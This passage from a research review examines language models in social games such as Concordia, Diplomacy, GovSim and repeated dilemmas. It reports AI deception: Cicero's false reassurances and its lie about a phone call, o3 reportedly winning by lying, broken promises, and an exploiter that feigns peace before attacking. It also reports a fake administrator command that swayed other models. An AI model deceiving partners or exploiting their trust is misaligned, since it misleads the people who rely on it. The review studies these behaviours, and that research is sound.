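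However, anything that makes a scenario harder would produce the same pattern. A scenario that requires persuasion may also be longer or have more characters to keep track of, and Gemma 2 could fail for those reasons. The labels also overlap heavily with the settings. As listed, persuasion applies to every setting except Haggling, and convention following applies only to Reality Show. Unless the analysis used finer labels for individual scenarios, the "persuasion" effect is mostly the difference between Haggling and the other settings. Haggling mainly requires agreeing on a price, which a small model may find easier to follow than a dispute among several people.

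A better test would compare two versions of the same scenario. In one, Nora has to persuade her co-workers. In the other, the game master tells her that exactly three others will strike no matter what she says, so she only has to see that 10 coins is more than 6. If agents did badly in both versions, the problem would be reading or arithmetic, not persuasion.

The same doubt applies to the finding that persuasion was the main ability separating the best entries from the rational agent. That finding comes from capability profiles like those in the Melting Pot contest. To build them, the researchers kept only labels associated with lower scores, and they showed profiles only for entries whose scores the model could predict reasonably well. For some entries, the predictions were worse than guessing the entry's average score. Persuasion is a plausible advantage in games like Nora's, but the profiles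 can't separate it from a general ability to cope with the harder settings.

Smith and colleagues also had a language model describe the agents' behaviour and rate it on traits such as fairness and empathy. Agents with higher ratings tended to earn more. But the descriptions could miss important details. In one haggling scene, a merchant called Maeve said she had paid two coins each for some bruised apples, then offered to sell them for one and a quarter, which would be a loss if she was telling the truth. The description praised her adaptability and cooperative intent but did not mention the loss.

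### Why scores fell in the hidden scenarios

Several entrants reported that their scores dropped between development and the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest that these entrants may have overfitted by tuning their scaffolds to the public scenarios. If so, the low final scores do not show a fundamental limit on how well language models can cooperate.

Overfitting is plausible, since entrants could submit every day and watched the leaderboard closely, but there are other explanations. The hidden scenarios included uncooperative characters, which may have made them harder for everyone. Entrants also complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model during the contest.

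Luck could also produce a drop. If an agent's true average is 0.45 and its score varies between submissions with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 20 submissions would score about 0.54 on average, without any improvement to the agent. On a new test, the agent would score around 0.45 again, and its developer would see a sharp fall. Entrants did notice that the leaderboard was volatile.

The rational agent's scores could help separate these explanations. Entrants had not tuned it to the public scenarios, so if it also scored much lower in the hidden ones, the hidden scenarios were probably harder. If only the entries' scores fell, overfitting or lucky submissions would be more likely. Smith and colleagues do not report this comparison.

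Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the contest with newer models as of December 2026. If a rerun replaced Gemma 2 everywhere, the game master and background characters would improve along with the agents, so scores might rise because the scenes made more sense or the other characters became more reasonable. A more informative rerun would keep the game master and background characters fixed and change only the model behind the agents under test. Running that model with both the winning scaffold and a minimal one would also show whether the winning scaffold still helps.

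## Diplomacy, alliances and honesty

In the Concordia contest, a language model determined the outcomes of the characters' words and actions. The board game Diplomacy also involves negotiation in ordinary language, but fixed rules determine the result of every move, so researchers can compare what a player promised with what it did. Meta's program Cicero reached the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022. Researchers have since disagreed about whether it was honest and whether its messages helped it win.

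### Seven players and 34 supply centres

Each player controls the armies and fleets of a European power before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, each of which can maintain one unit, and a player wins by being the first to hold 18. Every turn, the players negotiate in private and then write secret orders, which all take effect at once. Agreements are not binding, and the game uses no dice.

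All units are equally strong, so a lone attacker can't dislodge a lone defender. If a French army attacks a German army in Belgium, neither moves. If an English fleet in the North Sea supports the attack, it is two against one and France takes Belgium. England gains no territory from this, so it will want something in return, perhaps French support next turn. But France can promise that support and then order something else.

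Standard Diplomacy is zero-sum across all seven players, because no two players can hold the same centre, so no agreement can make everyone better off. Any two players can still gain by combining against a third, and a power that starts with three or four centres has little chance of reaching the 18 needed to win without help. Each pair of players therefore has mixed motives, because they gain by working together for a while but only one of them can win.

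### How Cicero planned and talked

Cicero joined a planning program to a language model. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), describe a cycle that it repeated whenever it sent or received a message:

1. **Predict.** Cicero estimates what each player will do, given the board and the conversations so far.
2. **Plan.** It chooses its own best move. For the player it is talking to, it considers only moves that player is already likely to make, and picks the one most useful to Cicero. These two choices are called the intent.
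3. **Write.** A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on the messages from 40,408 online games, writes a message that fits the intent.
4. **Filter.** Other programs reject messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would hurt Cicero's position, for example by revealing an attack to its target.

When the negotiation period ends, Cicero plays the move from its latest plan.

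The prediction step assumes that each player chooses a policy to maximise

expected result − λ × *D*(policy, human-like policy)

The human-like policy, learned from recorded games, predicts what people do in that position after that conversation. The second term is the same kind of penalty that kept the Hanabi proxies close to human play. Meta's researchers needed this because an earlier program, trained purely by self-play, was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did badly in games with several people. Like the Hanabi agents, it had learned habits that its human partners didn't share.

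Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. It averaged 25.8% of the available score, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. Seven equal players would average 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. The other players didn't know that Cicero was a program, and none of their in-game messages suggested that they suspected it.

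### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues say they made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They inferred the link between messages and intents from games in which players seemed to be telling the truth, and Cicero based its messages on the move it actually planned to play that turn. Experts checked unfiltered messages for 126 situations and judged 93% consistent with Cicero's plan.

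Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, searched the game records and found several cases that don't fit this description:

- As France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany that they could attack.
- As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. It explained afterwards that it had expected Russia to attack first.
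- After a ten-minute technical failure, it told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Cicero's design explains how both accounts can be partly right. Its messages had to match its current plan, but its plan hardly had to match its earlier messages. When choosing its own move, it maximised

expected result + 0.003 × log(probability that a person would make this move after this conversation)

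Suppose a person who had made a promise would keep it with probability 0.9 and make a particular treacherous move with probability 0.01. The second term then favours keeping the promise by 0.003 × (log 0.9 − log 0.01), or about 0.0135. If the whole game is worth 1, Cicero would break the promise for a gain of 1.4% of the game, so a promise that was sincere when Cicero made it could become unreliable a minute later.

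Park and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero had planned the attack before it reassured England. A possible explanation is that the planner chose moves only for the current turn. A model that imitated people filled in the intent for later turns, so a promise about the future may have reflected what human players tend to say rather than anything Cicero had planned.

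The rest of the disagreement is about the word "deception". Park and colleagues define it as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than the truth, which requires no intention to deceive. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) takes a similar view, classifying Cicero as deceptive by its effects while accepting that its developers aimed for honesty. For someone deciding whether to rely on such a program, the effects matter more. But a few striking transcripts can't show how often Cicero misled people, or whether it did so more than its opponents did.

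### Strategy or communication?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured this and tested whether Cicero needed to communicate to win. They first ran 180 games among copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The three used either full language, messages about game actions only, or random messages from old games.

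The kind of message made almost no difference. Messages about game actions did best, adding an estimated 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, but the margin of error included zero. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. However, copies of Cicero predict one another's moves with the same software, so they may rely less on messages than players who don't share it. A more direct test would restrict Cicero's messages in games with people.

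The researchers did run 24 games with people, but they left Cicero's language intact. Cicero won 20 of them, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 if every seat had an equal chance. The average number of centres is better evidence of its strength, since Cicero's average was higher than people's in all seven positions. The gap was largest for Austria (7.9 against 1.0) and smallest for Italy (4.1 against 3.9).

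Before each negotiation, people entered the moves they planned, and the researchers logged Cicero's plans. A program then translated messages into moves. It counted a broken commitment when a player said they would make a move and didn't, and a successful persuasion when a player made a suggested move that was not in their original plan.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Success rate of persuasion attempts |
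|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 53 (0.8%) | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) | 7.0% |

By this measure, Cicero was more reliable than the people it played. The human players nevertheless thought that 14.4% of its messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They knew that programs were playing and became good at spotting them, which may have made them suspicious. They also reported lying more to Cicero, in about 5% of their messages to it compared with 2% of those to people.

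The figures for broken commitments are rough, because only about half of the cases the program flagged were real and it missed nearly 30% of the real ones. It could check promises about particular moves but not promises to be allies, which feature in several of Park and colleagues' examples. Cicero may therefore have kept most of its promises about moves while breaking some about alliances.

The persuasion figures have a similar problem. Cicero proposed moves that it predicted its partner was already likely to make, and a proposal that matches the partner's plan can't count as persuasion. This design may partly explain its low success rate. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, was harsher in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), calling what Cicero says over a game "garbage" that doesn't reflect what it is doing. That description is hard to reconcile with the low rate of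 broken commitments in his own study.

Overall, the evidence supports Wongkamjan and colleagues' conclusion that Cicero won mainly through strategy. It is at least plausible, though, that people win partly by talking. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label eight tactics in games between people, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. All eight correlated weakly with larger gains in supply centres (0.13 to 0.24). Eventual winners also used them more than losers who held the same number of centres, though good players may simply do more of everything. A program with a strong enough planner doesn't need to talk to win, which is why *Cooperate to Compete* replaces Diplomacy with a simpler conquest game that demands less planning.

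### Welfare Diplomacy

Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, changed the scoring so that all seven players can gain together. The game lasts a fixed number of years and nobody wins outright. Each winter, every player receives

welfare points = supply centres − military units

and tries to collect as many points as possible. An army now costs a point a year, but a player without one is easy to rob.

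In the best peaceful outcome, six players take five of the 34 centres each and the seventh takes four during the first year, and then they all disband every unit. Over ten years, the six earn 50 points each and the seventh earns 40. If they all kept a unit for every centre, they would earn nothing.

Now suppose player A defects (this part of the example is invented and ignores geography). A builds three units in the third winter, takes three centres from B in year four and three from C in year five, and then disarms again. A earns 5 points in each of the first two winters, 2 in the third, 5 in the fourth, and 11 in each of the last six.

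| | Everyone stays disarmed | A defects |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 83 |
| B | 50 | 29 |
| C | 50 | 32 |
| D, E and F | 50 each | 50 each |
| G | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 340 | 334 |
| Root Nash welfare, per year | 4.84 | 4.52 |

The total barely changes, because conquest moves centres from one player to another and the only points lost are those A gives up to keep its army. Mukobi and colleagues therefore use Nash welfare, which falls further than the total when some players do badly. Here it is the geometric mean of the players' yearly averages, so it is on the same scale as a single player's points. Even this measure falls by only 7% in this example, although B loses 42% of its points.

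In a simplified version of the game, the researchers proved that disarming can be an equilibrium if the other players punish anyone who rearms. Disarming earlier is better for everyone but harder to sustain, because players without armies must be able to rebuild them and retaliate together. If they all wait until the last winter to disarm, there is little risk, but they collect points only once.

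The researchers then tested language models in games with copies of themselves. GPT-4 had the highest Nash welfare, and Claude 2.0 also did better than random play, but many of the other models did not. The models also took far fewer centres from one another than in standard Diplomacy.

To test whether this peace would survive a defector, the researchers built an exploiter that played like GPT-4 until the other players had ten or fewer units in total or three in-game years had passed. It then switched to a conquest program trained for standard Diplomacy, and disarmed again in time to collect points. A single exploiter profited at the others' expense. The language models kept disarming beside an obvious aggressor and attributing peaceful motives to it. Their high welfare in self-play came partly from trusting every player, which works only when no one exploits that trust. The experiment used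 2023 models and five games per condition, so it is better evidence of the weakness of self-play scores than of how current models behave.

### Language models in standard Diplomacy

By 2025, general language models could play standard Diplomacy without special training. In an account published by the media company Every, Alex Duffy described AI Diplomacy, in which seven models compete at a time. He wanted to know which models were trustworthy and which would win under pressure. Product Hunt's launch note, *ai diplomacy*, describes OpenAI's o3 as winning by lying and Claude 4 Opus as refusing to betray anyone even when losing.

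A more controlled test followed. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. Games ran until 1925 at the latest. The score was

last year alive + supply centres + years left after a win

The published scores imply that years are counted from 1900. On that basis, a player that survives with 12 centres scores 25 + 12 = 37, and one that wins in 1920 with 18 centres scores 25 + 18 + 5 = 48. The top three models were o3 with 41.2, Kimi-K2 with 40.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 39.5, which are too close to separate. The lowest of the 12 listed models, Gemma 3 12B, scored 29.4. Each model faced only one weak opponent from one starting position, so a model that did well here could still fail against stronger negotiators.

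Prompts made a large difference. Mistral-Small initially ordered 58.9% of its units to hold their positions. This fell to 24.1% over a series of increasingly aggressive prompts, the last of which included the warning that holding meant a "0% WIN RATE". With that last prompt, Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten as France instead of three. The main benchmark used plainer prompts, so its ranking may partly reflect which models attack without being told to.

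Duffy and colleagues found that o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without negotiation, but by an insignificant 0.65 with it. They suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it reluctant to take their territory. In another experiment, models tried to win over hostile players, all run by Mistral-Small. Lies worked 11% of the time and a fake command from an administrator 31%, while appeals to reason or fairness had little success. The fake command exploits a weakness in how a model follows instructions and would be useless against a person.

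To measure promise-keeping, the researchers had one copy of GPT-4o find promises in the messages of four models and another judge whether the next orders kept them. These are the shares of promises broken, over eight games per model:

| Promise | Qwen3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi-K2 | Mistral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to attack | 34.1% | 18.9% | 49.3% | 28.7% |
| Not to interfere | 25.3% | 10.4% | 29.9% | 23.2% |
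| To attack together | 62.3% | 59.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| To support a unit | 74.4% | 65.8% | 71.8% | 76.0% |

Duffy and colleagues infer that models keep the promises that require the least sacrifice, but incompetence is another explanation. A player can keep a promise not to interfere by doing nothing, while supporting a unit requires a valid order, and the researchers report that models often got support orders wrong. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise. This measure of broken promises can't be compared directly with the one used for Cicero, which divided broken commitments by all messages, including those that promised nothing. The tracking covered neither o3 nor Claude, so it can't confirm the launch note's contrast between them.

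Work from 2026 uses stronger models but addresses different questions. In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 play a variant set in ancient China, each with the persona of a different state. Because every player is the same model, a win can't show that one model is better than another.

### Can one score cover winning, honesty and welfare?

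In standard Diplomacy, a score for winning is almost no guide to joint welfare or promise-keeping. The rules fix joint welfare, so no player can raise it. Promise-keeping varies among players who win equally often. Kimi-K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had nearly the same score, but Kimi-K2 broke 51% of its promises and Gemini broke 35%. Welfare Diplomacy makes joint gains visible, but total welfare can be high even when one player has taken from another. High Nash welfare among copies of the same model also doesn't show that they could handle a player who tries to exploit them.

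A rate of broken promises is not enough by itself either, because a player can keep it low by promising only what it would have done anyway. The informative cases are those where breaking a promise would benefit the player. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses Cicero's own value estimates to find proposals where deception is likely, and Duffy and colleagues' software can replay a single turn up to 120 times at a small fraction of the cost of full games. Combining the two would let researchers put different models in the same tempting position and record separately whether each keeps its promise and how much it loses by doing so.

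## Shared resources and repeated dilemmas for language models

Diplomacy demands so much planning that it is hard to isolate a model's willingness to cooperate. In simpler social dilemmas, a player only has to decide how much to take from a shared resource, how much to give to a shared fund, or whether to defect on a partner. Language models differ widely in how much they cooperate in these games, but the same model can switch between selfish and cooperative play when researchers change one sentence of the prompt.

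### Five agents and a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model live off a shared resource for up to 12 months. They fish in a lake, graze sheep on a pasture or run factories that pollute a river, and the arithmetic is the same in all three. A month at the lake goes like this:

1. Each agent privately decides how many tons of fish to catch.
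2. Everyone learns what the others caught, and the agents talk.
3. The remaining fish double in number, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses and nobody can fish again.

The lake starts full. If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 tons remain and double to 100, so the group can continue indefinitely. If each catches just one ton more, the lake is empty in the fourth month:

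| Month | Stock | Catch | Left | Stock after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 55 | 45 | 90 |
| 2 | 90 | 55 | 35 | 70 |
| 3 | 70 | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The damage compounds because missing fish don't breed:

new shortfall = 2 × (old shortfall + monthly excess)

If the agents together overfish by 5 tons a month, the lake's shortfall grows from 10 tons to 30 to 70. Each agent ends up with 39 tons instead of the 120 it could have caught in a year. The mistake is easy to repair early on, since the lake would refill if each agent caught 8 tons in the second month.

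Greed can still benefit an individual. Suppose one agent catches 20 tons in the first month while the others catch 10 each. The stock falls to 80 tons, and each agent must limit its catch to 6 tons in the second month for the lake to refill. If they all do so, the greedy agent gets 26 tons over the two months and the others get 16 each. Each would have had 20 if all had caught 10 tons a month.

### What survival depended on

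Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models. GPT-4o did best, but it sustained the resource for all 12 months in only 53.3% of its runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7% and GPT-4 Turbo in 40%. Most of the smaller models never lasted the full 12 months and usually exhausted the resource in the first month or two. Agents can't talk until they have harvested once, so a first-month collapse is no evidence about their negotiating skill.

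Many models seem to have failed at something more basic. When asked to choose a harvest without any group discussion, they picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. A model's accuracy on this question accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time. Discussion did help the four best models, which overused the resource 22% more without it. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit the resource could sustain.

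One prompt applied the moral question "What if everybody does that?" by telling agents that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. This raised average survival time by four months. However, the amount in the prompt was the sustainable limit, so a model could succeed by copying the number. Asking the question without giving the number would better test whether moral reasoning helps.

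A year later, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the lake experiment with three runs per model and found the same models passing and failing. They also retold the game as a shared house where agents must clear rubbish before it makes the house unliveable, with the same underlying mathematics. These are the average numbers of months survived:

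| Model | Lake | Lake, with the limit in the prompt | Rubbish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 | 8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Curvo and colleagues suggest that models work harder to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. They also noticed that agents proposed a rota for the rubbish but never proposed one at the lake. Another possible explanation is that models tend to name large numbers, which would empty the lake but keep the house clean.

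Survival is also a weak measure of success. GPT-4o's lake survived in every run, but each agent caught only 71 of the possible 120 tons. A perfect score doesn't require social reasoning. *Kant-Q* (2026) describes a simple learning program with no language that catches the full 120 tons per agent in a version of the same fishery. It learns a single action for all five agents, so it only learns what happens when everyone acts the same way. Unlike the language models, it practised the game first.

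Newer models have done better, but not perfectly. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a simulated lake where agents also starve if they can't cover a need of 7 tons a month. Even when the lake could easily feed all five agents, all five survived to the end in only 52.5% of the 40 runs, and at least one survived in 72.5%. When agents could write binding laws and vote on them, all five survived in 75% of runs, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. None of the eight models was among the strongest of late 2026.

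### Ten rounds with the same partner

Games with only two players make it easier to see how a model responds to a particular partner. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models play 144 kinds of two-player game for ten rounds each. GPT-4, the strongest, did well in the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games but worse in games where the players need to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

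"Well" here means a high share of the points a player could have scored if both players had always acted in its favour. In Akata and colleagues' main Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0. Two players who always cooperate therefore score only 80% each, while a player who always defects against a constant cooperator scores 100%.

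GPT-4's play fits that measure. It started by cooperating, but after a single defection by its partner it defected for the rest of the game, even if the partner cooperated from then on. It also failed to adapt in the Battle of the Sexes, where two people want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. If they choose the same place, the one who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7; otherwise both get nothing. People often solve this by taking turns, but when GPT-4 played with a program that took turns, it chose its own preferred place every time.

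The table shows what these habits earn over ten rounds, calculated from the payoffs:

| Game and partner | GPT-4's approach | GPT-4 | Partner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, partner defects once | Never forgive | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| | Forgive at once | 72 | 82 | 154 |
| Battle of the Sexes, partner takes turns | Insist on its favourite | 50 | 35 | 85 |
| | Take turns | 85 | 85 | 170 |

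In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 gained by refusing to forgive, because its partner never retaliated. In the Battle of the Sexes, it failed to take turns, which hurt both players. When asked, it correctly predicted its partner's moves from the fifth round onwards, but it didn't use those predictions to choose its own moves. It began to take turns when prompted to predict its partner's move before choosing its own.

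The same prompt also helped when GPT-4 played with 195 people. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players chose the same option more often and the people scored higher. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but people's scores did not change significantly. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and in the games between models it had to answer with a single token, without reasoning first. Newer models that reason before answering may not need the prompt.

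### Do reasoning models contribute less?

More reasoning does not always produce more cooperation. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested this in a public goods game with seven copies of a model and 15 rounds. Each agent gets 20 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a common fund:

payoff = 20 − own contribution + 1.6 × (total contributions) / (number of members)

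If all seven share one fund, each contributed token returns 1.6 tokens to the group, of which the giver gets only about 0.23. Each player ends up with 32 tokens if they all contribute everything and 20 if nobody contributes.

Each round, agents also choose between two groups, each with its own fund. In one group, members can use a separate allowance to reward or punish one another. For each token spent on punishment, the target loses three tokens. Agents can't talk, and the program reshuffles their names every round, so no agent can build a personal reputation.

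| Model | Reasoning model? | Average contribution, out of 20 | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.39 | 69% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.24 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.28 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.07 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.57 | 30% |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.71 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.34 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 14.88 | 0% |
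| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 18.71 | 0% |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every non-reasoning model. People contributed 18.3 tokens in the 2006 experiment that inspired the design. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation.

That conclusion is sound, but the data don't support the title's stronger claim, because the models differ in much more than whether they reason. The best comparison holds the model fixed, and it shows the opposite result. o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more. It also earned less, with 43.7 tokens a round at low effort and 37.0 at high effort. Punishment is a likely cause, because the high-effort agents punished much more relative to how often they rewarded. A model can therefore look more cooperative by its contributions while its group earns less.

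The prompt also gave the agents no goal. One model may treat the game as a textbook exercise and try to maximise its own tokens, while another may try to be a good group member. Low contributions could therefore reflect a model's interpretation of the task as much as its attitude to others.

### How stable is a model's behaviour?

If a model has a stable disposition to cooperate, changes to a game that leave its incentives alone should have little effect on how the model plays. Some of GPT-4's habits persisted when Akata and colleagues changed the order and names of the moves, replaced points with dollars or coins, added explicit goals, and retold the games as a cooking competition or a joint project. GPT-4 remained unforgiving in nearly every version of the Prisoner's Dilemma and never learned to take turns in the Battle of the Sexes. But it started to forgive when told that the other player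 sometimes makes mistakes.

Instructions about goals can have a large effect. Piatti and colleagues took a group of four GPT-4o agents that had already had three months to establish a catch limit, and added another GPT-4o agent prompted to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, although in some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

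The mix of models in a group also affects whether a shared resource lasts. In Curvo and colleagues' study, a single GPT-4o-mini overfished at first but cut back after talking to four copies of DeepSeek-V3, and the fish stock lasted the year in every run. With three copies of GPT-4o-mini and two of DeepSeek-V3, the stock always collapsed in the first month.

Rehm found that wording had an even larger effect. He had models vote on a law that would permanently remove one agent from a fishing community, and added different short notes to the prompt. The share of models voting for their own removal ranged from 2.5% to 91% depending on the note, and appeals to the community raised it. In a separate test, agents passed a removal law 8% of the time when a preview named the victim, but 55% of the time when the law would remove someone only in a later round.

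### Playing with someone similar

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, August 2026) shows that a model's choices can depend heavily on what it believes about its partner. Nine models played a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with instructions to maximise their own points. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got nothing. With no further information, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

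The researchers then told each model that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own. Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at higher levels.

The models' written reasoning contains two main lines of argument. In one, the other agent has already made an independent choice, so defecting pays more whatever that choice is. This is causal decision theory. In the other, a model's own choice is evidence of what a similar agent will do, which is evidential decision theory. Let *s* be the chance that the other agent makes the same choice, and suppose that it otherwise defects. The expected points are then

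cooperate: *s* × 2 + (1 − *s*) × 0 = 2*s*

defect: *s* × 1 + (1 − *s*) × 1 = 1

so cooperating pays if *s* is above 50%. A few models assumed instead that a partner who doesn't make the same choice makes the opposite one. Defecting is then worth *s* × 1 + (1 − *s*) × 3 = 3 − 2*s*, and cooperating pays only above 75%. At 60% similarity, the two assumptions recommend opposite moves. The same model could also switch arguments between runs. Gemma 4 both cooperated and defected at 60%, and Claude Haiku did both at 80%.

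The model's written reasoning showed concern for its own points throughout but rarely for the two players' combined points, so most of this cooperation was not generosity. A cooperation rate alone would not distinguish a model that cares about its partner from one that cooperates because it expects its partner to copy it.

Kundu and colleagues then varied the set-up with five of the models:

- **Payoffs.** Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 changed little. Raising the reward for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5 or 10 lowered the predicted threshold from 50% to 20% or 10%, and Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma began cooperating at much lower similarity, roughly as predicted.
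- **Wording.** When the prompt described the partner as 20% different instead of 80% similar, Gemma stopped cooperating. It now did so only when the difference was 0%. Claude Haiku defected at every level.
- **Number of players.** Cooperation fell sharply in a three-player public goods game, where both of the others have to make the same choice.
- **Source of the score.** Some prompts based the similarity score on coin tosses or die rolls, which reveal nothing about how an agent makes decisions. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly disregarded such scores, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

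The study also shows how hard it is to disguise a famous game. Akata and colleagues had called the moves F and J so that models would not repeat what they had read about the Prisoner's Dilemma. Kundu and colleagues used A0 and A1, but Kimi K2.6 still referred to the game by name in its reasoning, and Gemini used the textbook symbols for the payoffs. When they replaced the payoffs with a ranking of the outcomes, models usually filled in the standard numbers. Changing the story disguises the game better, but as the rubbish game shows, it can also change how a model plays.

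Models can still have tendencies of their own. GPT-5.4 mini kept refusing to cooperate under every change to the Prisoner's Dilemma. But for most of the models, the cooperation rate depends on the prompt and the description of the partner as well as the model, much as a Hanabi score depends on both the model and its scaffold.

### Scoring reasons and messages

An agent may cooperate for several rounds just so that it can exploit its partner's trust later. Suppose two agents cooperate for the first nine rounds of a ten-round game. One writes that it values the partnership, and the other writes that it plans to defect in the last round. Their moves have been identical so far, so a test based only on moves cannot distinguish them.

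*M3-BENCH* tries to detect such differences by scoring three things separately in 24 games:

- **Actions.** Fixed rules count behaviour such as cooperation, retaliation and deception.
- **Reasons.** A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rates the explanation an agent writes for each decision, including its motives and its beliefs about the other players.
- **Messages.** A language model sorts each message into one of 15 categories. The score also reflects whether the agent's words matched its actions.

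The games range from single choices to repeated dilemmas, group dilemmas and games with hidden information. Eleven models and 50 people played them, with and without the chance to talk. These are some of the average scores, out of 100, for the games with hidden information:

| Player | Actions | Reasons | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.7 | 77.5 | 84.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 86.8 |
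| GPT-5 pro | 82.2 | 92.0 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale | 78.2 | 94.0 | 58.0 |

The reasoning models wrote the most highly rated explanations but communicated poorly, a contrast that adding the three scores together would hide. Judged by actions alone, GPT-5 pro looks slightly better than people. A high score for reasons doesn't show goodwill, because an opportunist can also reason well. Claude Opus 4.5 also judged its own explanations, though the ranking shows no obvious favouritism, and the researchers report that their main conclusions held with other judges.

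M3-Bench claims only to measure the quality and consistency of an agent's stated reasoning, because written reasons may not be what drives its choices. The paper argues that a mismatch between words and actions is still worth knowing about, since a model that promises to cooperate and then defects is a concern whatever the cause. Looking for mismatches doesn't help with an agent whose moves and explanations are both friendly until it has something to gain.

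One way to test a stated reason is to change what it depends on and see whether the behaviour changes. Several models in the similarity study explained their cooperation with an expected-value calculation, and when the payoffs changed, their choices changed roughly as the calculation predicted. This is fairly good evidence that the calculation influenced their choices. But the calculation also depends on the similarity score being informative about the partner, and Gemini and Claude Haiku kept cooperating when the score came from coin tosses.

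## Do the scores measure general social skill?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Nobody can observe social skill directly, so researchers have to judge a test of it by how its scores relate to other evidence. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers gave evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

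Researchers also disagree about what to measure. *SocialArena* (2026) defines social intelligence in language models as the ability to infer mental states and act to suit the social context while staying in role. The organisers of the Melting Pot and Concordia contests instead looked for agents that reach their goals in ways that also benefit others. In Concordia, staying in role could lose an agent points.

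### What each explanation predicts

If the scores reflect a general social skill, an agent that does well in one game should also do well with new partners, in new games and with reworded prompts. Training in one game should help in others, and programs that don't model other players should score badly. High scorers should also work well with others outside games, and not at other people's expense.

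If the scores reflect tricks, they should fall when researchers change what those tricks depend on, such as the partner, the prompt or the scoring rule.

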